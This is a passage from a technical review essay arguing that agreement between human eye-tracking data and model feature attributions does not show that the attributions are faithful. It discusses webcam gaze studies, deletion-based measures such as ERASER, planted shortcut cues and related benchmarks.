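Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Suppose the question is what a reviewer thought of a plot, and the marked answer in "The plot is unremarkable throughout" is the last two words. The readers' averaged shares for the five words, in order, were .05, .265, 0, .45 and .235. Two marked and three unmarked words make six pairs. "Unremarkable" has a higher score than all three unmarked words, while "throughout"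 has a higher score than "The" and "is" but a lower one than "plot". The marked word scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is .83. Random scores would give .5 on average.

| | English | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 126 | 51 | 19 |
| Texts | 71 | 42 | 25 |
| Average tokens per text | 97 | 96 | 80 |
| Average tokens per answer | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Median webcam accuracy | 24% | 35% | 42% |
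| Mean ROC-AUC of gaze | about .6 | about .6 | about .7 |

Webcam accuracy here is the share of gaze samples within 100 pixels of a point where the person had been told to look.

A score of .6 is better than chance but of little use for locating an answer. In an average English text, about 38 of the 94 other words would outrank a typical word of the answer. The higher German score could come from better webcams or shorter answers. There is some support for answer length, because in the English texts gaze scored about 10 points higher on short answers than on long ones. Spanish readers scored about the same as English readers despite having better webcams.

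Even .6 may overstate how much attention the answer itself received. The English scores fell the later the answer came in the text, and Brandl and colleagues suspect that people stopped reading once they had found it. Stopping has a large effect on this measure. Imagine a reader who gives every word equal time and stops at the answer, which lies a fraction q of the way through. All the words after it have a score of zero and lose, and the words before it tie, which counts as half a win. The expected ROC-AUC is

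(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2,

or .75 for an answer in the middle of the text. This reader pays no special attention to the answer and still does better than the English recordings. Answers are also often names or technical terms, which people look at for longer whatever the question. Scoring words by length and by position would show how much of the .6 is left for the search itself.

### Webcams, glasses and motivation

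To find out how much poor recordings had affected the results, the team repeated part of the English experiment with two groups of unpaid readers. Nineteen collaborators used their own computers, and ten people used the same laptop under the same lighting at the University of Copenhagen. Average webcam accuracy was more than 40 percent in both groups, compared with 24 percent among the paid crowd workers. The collaborators' gaze recovered the answers best, with a median ROC-AUC between .77 and .81.

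Brandl et al. attribute this large improvement to better tracking. Motivation may also have contributed, since the researchers' colleagues had no reason to hurry, while crowd workers earned the same if they read quickly. Dropping the least accurate recordings from the full English data improved the scores only slightly.

Even under controlled conditions, webcam accuracy ranged from 11 to 70 percent among the ten people in Copenhagen. It averaged 20 percent for the four who wore glasses and 54 percent for the other six, probably because lenses reflect light. A corpus that drops inaccurate recordings would therefore tend to exclude people with glasses, many of them older, and lose some of the variety of readers that makes webcams attractive.

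### Do gaze and rationales favour the same attributions?

Noisy gaze data would still be usable for evaluation if it ranked explanation methods in the same order as rationales do. Brandl and colleagues fine-tuned four multilingual models to find answers in XQuAD texts that were not in the gaze data. The models were multilingual BERT, a smaller copy of it, and two sizes of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. They trained each model separately for each of three languages, which gives 12 combinations, and explained its answers with five methods: first-layer attention, last-layer attention, attention rollout, layer-wise relevance propagation, and the gradient multiplied by the token's input vector.

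Relevance propagation recovered the marked answers best, with ROC-AUC scores from .67 to .96 depending on the model and language. A score of .96 means that only about four other words in an average English text would rank above a word of the answer. The attention-based scores were mostly below .65, about the same as gaze.

The task itself probably explains part of that success. A model of this kind scores every token as a possible start or end of the answer, and an attribution normally begins at the token the model picked. Much of the relevance can then pass straight down through the layers to the same position. The team also discarded texts on which a model's answer overlapped poorly with the correct one, so a method that mostly pointed to the model's answer would do very well on the remaining texts.

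The marked words can also omit evidence for the answer. One question in the corpus asks which article was published in 1937, and the marked words are the article's title. A careful reader has to check the year, and a good model should too, but both model attributions and human gaze match the marked words less well when they emphasize "1937".

To compare rankings, the researchers sorted the tokens from most to least important according to each attribution, then kept running totals of the attribution's scores and the human scores. The area under the curve of one total plotted against the other shows whether people also gave weight to the attribution's top words. The researchers ranked the five methods by this area twice, once with the marked answers as the human scores and once with gaze.

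In 9 of the 12 combinations the two rankings correlated significantly, with ρ between .52 and .97. These figures need care because only five methods were ranked. With five items and no ties, ρ moves in steps of .1 and only a value of 1 is significant at the 5 percent level, so the published values must rest on more than five points. Five methods in each of the three training runs would make 15 points, for which the threshold is about .52. If the team computed the values this way, the points are not independent, since three runs of one model will tend to order the methods alike, and the agreement is less certain than the significance levels suggest.

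The two gradient-based methods usually ranked above the attention-based ones when judged by the marked answers, though first-layer attention tended to rank first for the larger XLM-R, whether judged by the answers or by gaze. The order was less consistent when judged by gaze, and first-layer attention did better. This fits the earlier findings on GECO and ZuCo, where first-layer attention matched ordinary reading well and much of the match came from word length and frequency. People searching for an answer still spend most of their time on words that are not part of it, so a method that resembles reading in general scores higher against gaze by matching the attention to those words.

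### Whether gaze is a cheaper substitute

Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam data "can currently not yet fully replace high-quality rationale annotations", but are useful where collecting rationales is not feasible. The first claim is well supported. The second depends partly on cost, and it is doubtful that gaze saves money when answers are two or three words long. Crowd workers received at least $7 for reading ten texts, and each set of texts needed nine or more workers, so gaze data cost more than $6 a text before any recordings were discarded. One person can mark a short answer in well under a minute. Gaze would save more on tasks where annotators have to mark long passages or find it hard to say what influenced them.

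Gaze data show how hard the search for an answer was, which marked words do not. People answered less accurately on texts that they read for longer (correlations from −.23 in English to −.54 in German). In Spanish and German, answers were also less accurate when fixations were spread more evenly over the text. An evaluator could use reading times and fixation patterns to find questions on which even attentive people are unsure where the answer lies, and give the marked words less weight there.

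### Politeness: eyes, marks and gradients

Gaze and annotation have much less in common for politeness, which is spread over the wording of a message, than for the answer to a factual question, which is found in one place. In *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, de Langis and Kang (2022) used a laboratory eye tracker to record 20 people reading 90 short texts that were polite, impolite, positive or negative. Three annotators had already highlighted the words in each text that contributed to its style.

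The experiment used surprise to separate attention to style from ordinary reading. Before each block of ten texts, participants learned what style to expect, such as politeness in tweets, but two of the ten texts had a different style. An impolite tweet among polite ones should make readers linger on the words that make it impolite. Other participants read the same tweet in a block where they expected impolite tweets, so the difference between the groups should reflect style rather than the length or rarity of the words. This is a better control than anything in GECO or ZuCo, and it could be used for other properties of a text, such as sarcasm.

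The surprise lengthened reading times, but the effect was barely significant (a t-statistic of 2.4, compared with 31.9 for word length). Each person read 18 unexpected texts, so each text had only about four readers whom its style could have surprised.

de Langis and Kang compared gaze with the highlighted words and with integrated gradients from a BERT model trained to recognise the styles. They joined function words to a neighbouring content word, labelled the units above the median of each measure as salient, and divided the number of units that two measures shared by the number that either one picked out. Gaze overlapped with the highlights and with the gradients by between .26 and .31. All three overlapped by .05 to .06. The correlations between the scores themselves were mostly near zero.

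The observed overlaps are lower than those expected between random halves of a text, so they don't support the paper's interpretation of them as a possible bridge between human and machine perspectives. Two random halves share a quarter of the text's units and together cover three quarters, which gives an overlap of .33. Three random halves share one eighth and together cover seven eighths, which gives .14. Annotators may have highlighted fewer than half of the units, which would reduce the overlap expected by chance, but the near-zero correlations also suggest that the measures have little to do with one another.

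Some examples, such as "Thank you for your kind comment", suggest why. Annotators highlighted "thank you", while readers looked longer at "your kind comment". "Thank you" makes the sentence polite, but it is so familiar that people take it in at a glance. Reading time doesn't identify words that are decisive but easy to read. When the researchers added important words from each source to the prompts of GPT-3, an early large language model, its accuracy at recognising the styles hardly changed in most cases.

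Gaze follows people's judgements more closely when the task requires them to judge the text. In *Eyes Don't Lie* (Alacam, Hoeken and Zarrieß, 2024), participants rated how hateful they found each text, and the time they spent on particular words and the number of fixations varied systematically with their ratings. An advantage of this design is that the gaze and the judgement come from the same person. *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (2025) found that gaze also gives signs of whether an annotator is uncertain.

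### When the two human standards agree

Even if better cameras and clearer tasks made gaze and rationales agree perfectly, matching them would show only that an attribution was plausible, because both are measurements of people.

A model might answer the question about 1937 correctly without using the year, by picking the only quoted phrase in the paragraph because it has learned that answers to "What article ...?" are usually inside quotation marks. Annotators would mark the title and readers would look at it, but a faithful attribution would give its highest scores to the quotation marks. It would therefore score badly against both the marked words and the gaze, while an unfaithful attribution that highlighted the title would score well.

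*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, points out that such comparisons assume a model that predicts correctly has relied on the intended evidence. Keeping only the texts a model answered well, as the webcam study did, makes this assumption more reasonable but does not test it. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) scores plausibility and faithfulness separately on the same texts. It found that words marked by people strongly affected a model's ability to give the correct answer. Human marks can therefore be informative to a model, much as gaze was in the ZuCo relation search, but showing that they are requires a test on the model.

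### Newer corpora

Several recent corpora avoid some weaknesses of GECO and ZuCo. The largest is OneStop, which has more data than all earlier public corpora of native English readers combined, according to Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025). Its 360 participants read 30 newspaper articles one paragraph at a time. Half saw a question before each paragraph and half only afterwards, so the corpus covers both information seeking and ordinary reading of the same texts. Different people read in the two conditions, and second readings are recorded separately, so, unlike in ZuCo, the effect of the task is not mixed with the effect of rereading.

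Its marked passages are also closer to what a rationale should be. For each of the 486 questions, annotators marked the passage a reader needs to answer it, on average 32 words long. The passage seldom contains the answer word for word, so an attribution can't score well just by highlighting the words of the model's output. Annotators also marked passages that make one of the wrong answers tempting. When a model chooses that answer, a researcher can check whether its attribution shifts to the misleading passage and whether people who made the same mistake looked there.

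Every paragraph has three questions. Two depend on the same passage, or nearly the same one, and the third depends on another. A researcher could use this to get around the problem of word length by subtracting each word's reading time under one question from its reading time under another, doing the same with the attribution, and correlating the differences. A word has the same length and frequency whatever the question, so tracking only these would not raise an attribution's correlation.

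Such a test would have fewer readers per paragraph than the total of 360 suggests. Each paragraph has an original and a simplified version. Thirty people read each version for comprehension, but only ten read it with a given question in mind. If single readers agree with one another at about .40, as the ZuCo and GECO figures suggested, the reliability of the averages would be .95 for 30 readers and .87 for ten. Differences between two averages are less reliable than either average, but researchers could compensate by pooling data from the many paragraphs. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) describes a companion corpus with the same texts and design, read by 278 people who speak English as a second language.

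*EMTeC* addresses two limitations of Christie's novel, its single author and its possible presence in models' training data. In this corpus, 107 native speakers read new texts generated by three language models, ranging from poems to news articles. The corpus also includes the models' internal values, so a researcher can compare gaze with the computation that produced each word. This still compares different activities, since the model was choosing the next word while the person was reading a finished text.

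As of late 2026, no published study appears to have scored attributions against OneStop or EMTeC. Berzak and colleagues hope OneStop will be used for model interpretability, among other uses, but work on it so far concerns readability, repeated reading and detecting readers' goals. The EMTeC team also expects its data to help with interpreting language models.

Studies of smaller corpora have gone further by comparing gaze with language models. Besides the webcam study, Alacam and colleagues compared the words that an attribution method identified as important to hate-speech models with their participants' gaze and explanations. *OASST-ETC Dataset* correlated raw attention with the gaze of 24 people choosing between two chatbot answers, and found stronger correlations for answers on which the readers' choices were unanimous. Its participants marked no words as reasons, so the corpus cannot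 show whether they looked at the words that decided their choice. OneStop has the marked passages, the two kinds of reading and enough readers for a stricter comparison, and its texts and recordings are already public.

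## Why agreement with gaze does not show that an explanation is faithful

Treating a match with gaze as evidence of faithfulness depends on an inference that researchers seldom spell out:

1. Readers look longer at the words that matter to them.
2. The model relies on the words that matter to readers.
3. So an attribution that matches gaze reports what the model relied on.

Both premises are partly true. Readers spend more time on content words than on articles, and a good sentiment classifier has to respond to at least some of the words that express sentiment. But an attribution scores individual words, so the premises would have to hold for each word.

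### What reading time measures besides importance

Word length and frequency predict reading time well, as the GECO and ZuCo comparisons showed, but neither is a good measure of a word's importance. Skipping depends even less on meaning. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* (Heilbron, van Haren and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 108 readers in the Dundee, Provo and monolingual GECO corpora. It predicted skips from how strongly the earlier text pointed to a particular next word, how well a reader could have identified the word before looking at it, and the word's length and distance from the last fixation. Length and distance alone accounted for 94 percent of the variation in skipping that all these factors together could explain.

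In the invented sentence "The plot is unremarkable throughout", both readers skipped "is", probably mainly because it has only two letters. "No" and "not" are just as easy to skip, although either can reverse a reviewer's verdict.

A reader may also take in a skipped word. According to *Reduced Capacity for Parafoveal Processing (ReCaPP) Leads to Differences in Prediction*, native speakers can pick up the letters, sound and structure of a word near the point of fixation, and sometimes its meaning. Heilbron's team found that readers were more likely to return to a skipped word if it had been hard to identify beforehand. Some regressions therefore correct a jump that went too far, and the time spent on the word after such a regression counts toward its total reading time.

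Language has more influence on how long the eyes stay on a word. For gaze durations in GECO, Heilbron and colleagues found that a word's own properties, such as its frequency and class, accounted for 2.0 percent of the variation that nothing else explained. The preview of the word accounted for 1.6 percent and its predictability for 0.7 percent. The figures are small because individual readers' times are noisy. These factors mostly concern how easily someone recognises a word, not how much the word contributes to a judgement.

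*Linked linear mixed models* reviews evidence that the preceding and following words both affect how long a reader fixates on a word. *The eye-voice span during reading aloud* describes an analysis of German sentences where the previous word's frequency had a stronger effect than the frequency of the fixated word. Part of the time spent on "throughout" could therefore come from the effort of reading "unremarkable". A benchmark counts all of that time towards "throughout", so an attribution that correctly assigned all the importance to "unremarkable" would agree less with the gaze data.

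English readers also tend to slow down at the ends of clauses and sentences, which psychologists call the wrap-up effect. *Analyzing Wrap-Up Effects through an Information-Theoretic Lens* (2022) found that the surprisal of the preceding words often helped predict reading times at these points, but not in mid-sentence. The last word's reading time may therefore include time spent processing the whole sentence.

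The wrap-up effect is hard to correct for because its direction varies. In *Reverse wrap-up effects by reading scenario, boundary salience, and word position*, Wu and Kit (2026) found that 98 Chinese readers skipped words at the ends of clauses and sentences more often than other words. But more than a third of those final "words" were punctuation marks, so the reversal may partly reflect how little time punctuation takes to read.

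### Models that rely on other words

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but fails elsewhere. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) collects several documented cases. Models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another rely too much on negation words, and toxic-comment classifiers rely too much on words for social identities. BERT models trained on long film reviews learned to largely ignore the rest of the text when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

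Gaze would be more misleading in some of these cases than in others. Someone judging a review would probably look at "3 out of 10" too, so a faithful attribution might match gaze quite well. But a reader has no reason to linger on an identity word in a friendly comment. If the classifier labels that comment toxic because of the word, a faithful attribution has to rank the word first, and so would match gaze poorly.

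A main reason for wanting attributions is to find shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues mention heat maps that revealed medical image classifiers were using marks left by doctors. The maps were useful because they highlighted those marks instead of the disease.

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it uses a shortcut, because the pattern behind the shortcut usually appears in the test data too. The second premise therefore needs checking for each model and task.

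### Why the conclusion assumes its answer

Suppose two classifiers both give "The plot is unremarkable throughout" a .95 probability of being negative. One reacts only to "unremarkable". The other reacts only to "is", because the negative reviews in its training data were in the present tense and the positive ones in the past. A perfectly faithful attribution gives the whole score to the one word that each classifier uses. Compared with the two readers' averaged shares from earlier, the attributions have these correlations (ρ):

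| Attribution | Classifier that uses "unremarkable" | Classifier that uses "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly faithful | .71 | −.71 |
| Number of letters in each word | .90 | .90 |

Word length does not explain either classifier's output, but for both classifiers it matches gaze better than the faithful attribution does. Even for the sensible classifier, the faithful attribution scores only .71 because four of the five words tie at zero. This is the highest score possible on a five-word sentence for any attribution that credits a single word.

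The human scores are the same in both columns because the readers had no contact with either classifier. A gaze benchmark therefore gives a set of highlights the same score whichever model it is meant to explain, even though highlights that are faithful to one of these classifiers are wrong for the other.

The same point can be put in terms of probability. A match with gaze supports the claim that an attribution is faithful only as far as this ratio exceeds 1:

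P(match | faithful) / P(match | unfaithful).

A match with gaze supports faithfulness only if a faithful explanation is more likely to match than an unfaithful one. An unfaithful explanation can be likely to match, since an attribution that merely tracks word length often will. How likely a faithful explanation is to match depends on whether the model uses the words that people look at, which is what the explanation was meant to find out. If researchers already know that it does, they have much of the explanation before computing any attribution. If they don't know, they cannot tell whether a high match is evidence for or against faithfulness.

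A similar problem arises when chatbots cite sources. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have used the document, or it may have answered from memory and added the citation afterwards, and the output is the same either way. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their experiments, up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful. To find out whether a citation is faithful, a researcher has to do more than check that the document supports the answer. They have to intervene, for example by changing the documents and seeing whether the answer changes.

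### Deleting words: the ERASER measures

Researchers can intervene in the same way on the words of a sentence. Deleting "is" would distinguish the two invented classifiers, because one would lose its only evidence and the other's output would not change. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that tests of faithfulness are not equivalent.

The best-known deletion measures for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. It scores agreement with these marks separately from faithfulness, for which it has two measures:

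comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full text, r is the set of words that the attribution ranks highest, and m is the model's probability for the label it originally predicted. Suppose a classifier's probability of "negative" is .95 for the full sentence, .55 without "unremarkable" and .90 for "unremarkable" alone. Comprehensiveness is then .40 and sufficiency .05. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words it selects should lower the probability substantially, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly preserve it. For attributions that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and average the results.

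On film reviews, their classifier, an LSTM on top of BERT, gave these results:

| Attribution | Agreement with marked words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .417 | .129 | .097 |
| Gradients | .385 | .142 | .112 |
| LIME | .280 | .187 | .093 |
| Random scores | .259 | .058 | .330 |

Attention agrees best with people, followed by gradients and then LIME, but ranking the three by comprehensiveness reverses the order. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven datasets and the best agreement with people on five. On the other two, LIME scored highest on both measures, so plausibility and faithfulness can coincide, but nobody could have identified those two datasets from the human marks alone.

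LIME has some advantage in this comparison because it computes its scores by removing words, as the test does. The test also shares a weakness with the ZuCo experiment: it relies on the model's outputs for fragments of text.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far the scores can depend on a model's output for fragments of text. They trained a second model to recognise whether an input was a whole text, the highlighted words alone or the text without them. Whole texts went to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stayed the same. For fragments, the system returned whatever probability would improve the score. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from .18 to .89 and that of random highlights from .01 to .65. Random highlights therefore scored higher than LIME had with the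 unmodified classifier (.38).

Such a system would have to be built deliberately, but ordinary classifiers also react to fragments in ways that nobody trained or checked. Long texts can also repeat the same evidence, as film reviews do with their verdicts, so even a faithful attribution can have low comprehensiveness. After Hsia and colleagues removed the top tenth of the words from each film review, the unmodified classifier was still 77.7 percent confident of its original answer on average.

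Hase and colleagues proposed training the model on partly hidden texts, which makes fragments closer to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a stated kind of change to the input only if its scores predict the effect of that change within a set tolerance and the model was trained on texts changed in that way. This definition makes claims of faithfulness precise enough to check, but it rules out deletion tests on most of the fine-tuned classifiers in the gaze studies, because those classifiers were trained on complete sentences.

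Training the evaluation model on fragments is not enough either. EVAL-X, another evaluation method, scores highlights with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. Hsia's team obtained optimal scores from it with highlights that merely encoded the answer. For example, highlights could encode the answer by marking a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

Some graded versions of the deletion test remove more of a token the higher its score, so methods that distribute their scores differently also remove different amounts of information overall. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss of information. This correction would matter in any comparison with gaze, which spreads importance over many words.

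Another test checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real text and its output for a blank one. For the invented classifiers, that difference could be .95 − .50 = .45. An attribution that gave each of the five words a score of .09 would pass this test, even for the classifier that uses only "is".

### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

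Deletion tests estimate which words matter to a model. Bastings, Ebert and their co-authors instead built models for which they already knew which words mattered. They added 20 percent more examples to sets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and in the added examples artificial tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a text with the token "#0" belonged to class 0 and a text with "#1" to class 1. In harder versions, the token determined the label only if another special token was present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens.

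They then verified that the models had learned the cue. On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, every BERT model trained with the cue scored at least 99.7 percent, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent, the chance level. The planted tokens were therefore the ground truth for these texts, and a faithful attribution should rank them first.

The table shows precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the cue. Each range covers nine combinations of dataset and cue, with each method at its best setting.

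| Attribution | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | .87–1.00 | .37–1.00 |
| LIME | .59–1.00 | .66–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | .47–.99 | .67–1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | .29–.59 | .35–1.00 |

The length of the gradient, which Hollenstein and Beinborn's saliency is based on, was the best method for BERT but often poor for the LSTM. A change as small as averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length lowered precision for BERT to below .50. The best method in ERASER was also different, perhaps partly because ERASER's classifier had an LSTM on top of BERT.

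Gradient length thus does well in this test on BERT and also agrees well with gaze, but this doesn't validate gaze as a test of faithfulness. The gaze data would be the same for an LSTM, so nobody could have learned from them that the method finds the cue less reliably in that model.

Planted cues, however, are simpler than most real evidence, and success on one cue may not carry over to another. On the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the input found every single-token cue but scored as low as .35 on a two-token cue. Each result also comes from a single training run on an English two-class task. Finally, we can be certain what the model relied on only for texts that contain the cue, not for ordinary reviews.

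The cue can also be an existing word rather than an artificial token, provided no example in the data contradicts the rule. A researcher could make "is" determine the label, verify that the model uses it, and explain the model's predictions on ZuCo's film reviews. The experiment would need no new eye-tracking, and would show how well a faithful attribution agrees with gaze when the model relies on a word that readers skip.

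### The other GECO

Another dataset for testing explanations is also called GECO, but its name refers to gender-controlled text and it has no eye-tracking data. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For example, "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his uncle". The two datasets are easier to confuse because both have links to Project Gutenberg. The eye-tracking corpus uses a novel from the site, and the gender corpus used the site's list of popular books to choose the summaries.

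A model has to identify which version of a sentence it was given. The changed words are the ground truth because the rest of the sentence stays essentially the same. The score, mass accuracy, is the share of an attribution's total that falls on the changed words. An attribution that gives 0.9 to "she" and 0.1 to "heart" scores 0.9, even if it ignores "her" and "aunt". Wilming and colleagues chose this measure because a model may use only some of the changed words.

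For BERT, integrated gradients was the most consistent method, but no method matched a baseline that scored words by how strongly they were associated with the labels in the dataset. Like word length in the gaze benchmarks, this baseline does not use the model. It scores well for a similar reason, because mass accuracy measures whether an attribution falls on the words that are informative in the data. Wilming's team call this view of correctness data-centric and do not equate it with faithfulness.

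If BERT has learned to treat "kitchen" as a sign of a female subject, a faithful attribution should highlight "kitchen", but this would lower its mass accuracy. A developer cannot tell from the score alone whether an attribution is poor or accurately reflects a biased model. In one version of the task, the model must also identify the gender of the grammatical subject only, so it may properly use unmarked words to work out who the subject is.

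The planted-cue data avoid some of this ambiguity because the researchers checked separately that the models used the cue. High accuracy on gender-controlled GECO shows that a model uses some of the changed words, but the model may also use other information.

### More plausible explanations, same shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) used images to test whether developers could make the second premise true by training a model until its explanations match human evidence. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square whose colour corresponded to the type of clothing in up to 95 percent of the training images. They then trained some models with an extra penalty for attributions that fell outside the clothing.

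Averaged over settings, the penalty raised the share of the attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer predicted the answer. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it improved plausibility less than the penalty did. The objectives that most improved the explanations therefore changed the models' behaviour less than others did.

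In one setting with a strong coloured-square shortcut, a combination of these methods improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but the explanations became less faithful in a deletion-style test. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations shifted towards the clothing more than the model did. The untreated model's explanations could be very faithful because they highlighted the square the model relied on.

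This evidence comes from artificial images, and gaze studies usually score finished explanations without training on the human data. But a researcher who picks the attribution method that best matches gaze is also selecting for appearance, though less strongly. The result is a good reason not to infer from better-looking explanations that a model relies less on shortcuts.

Gaze is ground truth for where people looked, but not for what a model used. Some researchers still describe it as the correct answer. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared heat maps from three families of image models with the gaze of people viewing birds, chest X-rays and faces. It describes the eye-tracking data as "treated as ground truth" and calls agreement with the data fidelity to human gaze.

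Stefani and colleagues kept the gaze data out of training, which supports the narrower claim that any resemblance arose without being forced. But they also used different attribution methods for different families of model, so a difference in resemblance could come from the method instead of the model. The resemblance also depends on the measure used, since maps for the Vision Mamba family overlapped almost completely with gaze by one measure but had almost no linear correlation with it.

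### What gaze can measure

None of this makes gaze benchmarks worthless, because several of their uses do not depend on the inference.

Gaze data can help to study whether models process text as people do. Researchers have to control for word length, frequency, position and sentence length, and compare the match between attribution and gaze with the noise ceiling. They also need an attribution that other tests have already shown to be faithful. Otherwise, a match shows only that the attribution resembles human reading, and the model may still process text differently. Since this use of gaze requires a faithful attribution from the start, the match cannot prove that the attribution is faithful.

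Gaze may also help to measure plausibility. Sun treats plausibility, faithfulness and utility (whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal) as complementary. If two attributions do equally well in tests of faithfulness, researchers can reasonably prefer the one that people find easier to understand. But looking at a word for a long time is not the same as finding it convincing as a reason, as the politeness study showed with "thank you". Before using gaze to measure plausibility, researchers should check that it predicts people's ratings of explanations on the same task.

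A poor match with gaze can be a useful warning. If a sentiment classifier's attributions keep giving high scores to "is", the developer should change or delete that word and see whether the output changes. Relying on this warning requires an attribution method that has found planted cues in the same kind of model, and a record of how well that model usually matches gaze, since scores for single sentences vary widely. A good match does not show that a model is free of shortcuts, because the model may use a shortcut that people also look at, or the attribution may fail to show one that they do not look at.

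The case for treating gaze as evidence of faithfulness is strongest when people and the model do the same task and behave alike. Suppose people change their verdict when "unremarkable" becomes "remarkable", but not when "is" becomes "was". If the model does the same over many such sentence pairs, including pairs designed to separate meaning from likely shortcuts, this directly supports the premise that it relies on the words that matter to readers.

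Gaze can then add evidence if the readers were doing the task, as in ZuCo's relation search, and the researcher has removed the effects of ordinary reading. One way to remove them is to compare reading times for the same text under two different questions. Most of the evidence still comes from the altered sentences, and gaze extends it, with less certainty, to sentences that nobody has altered.
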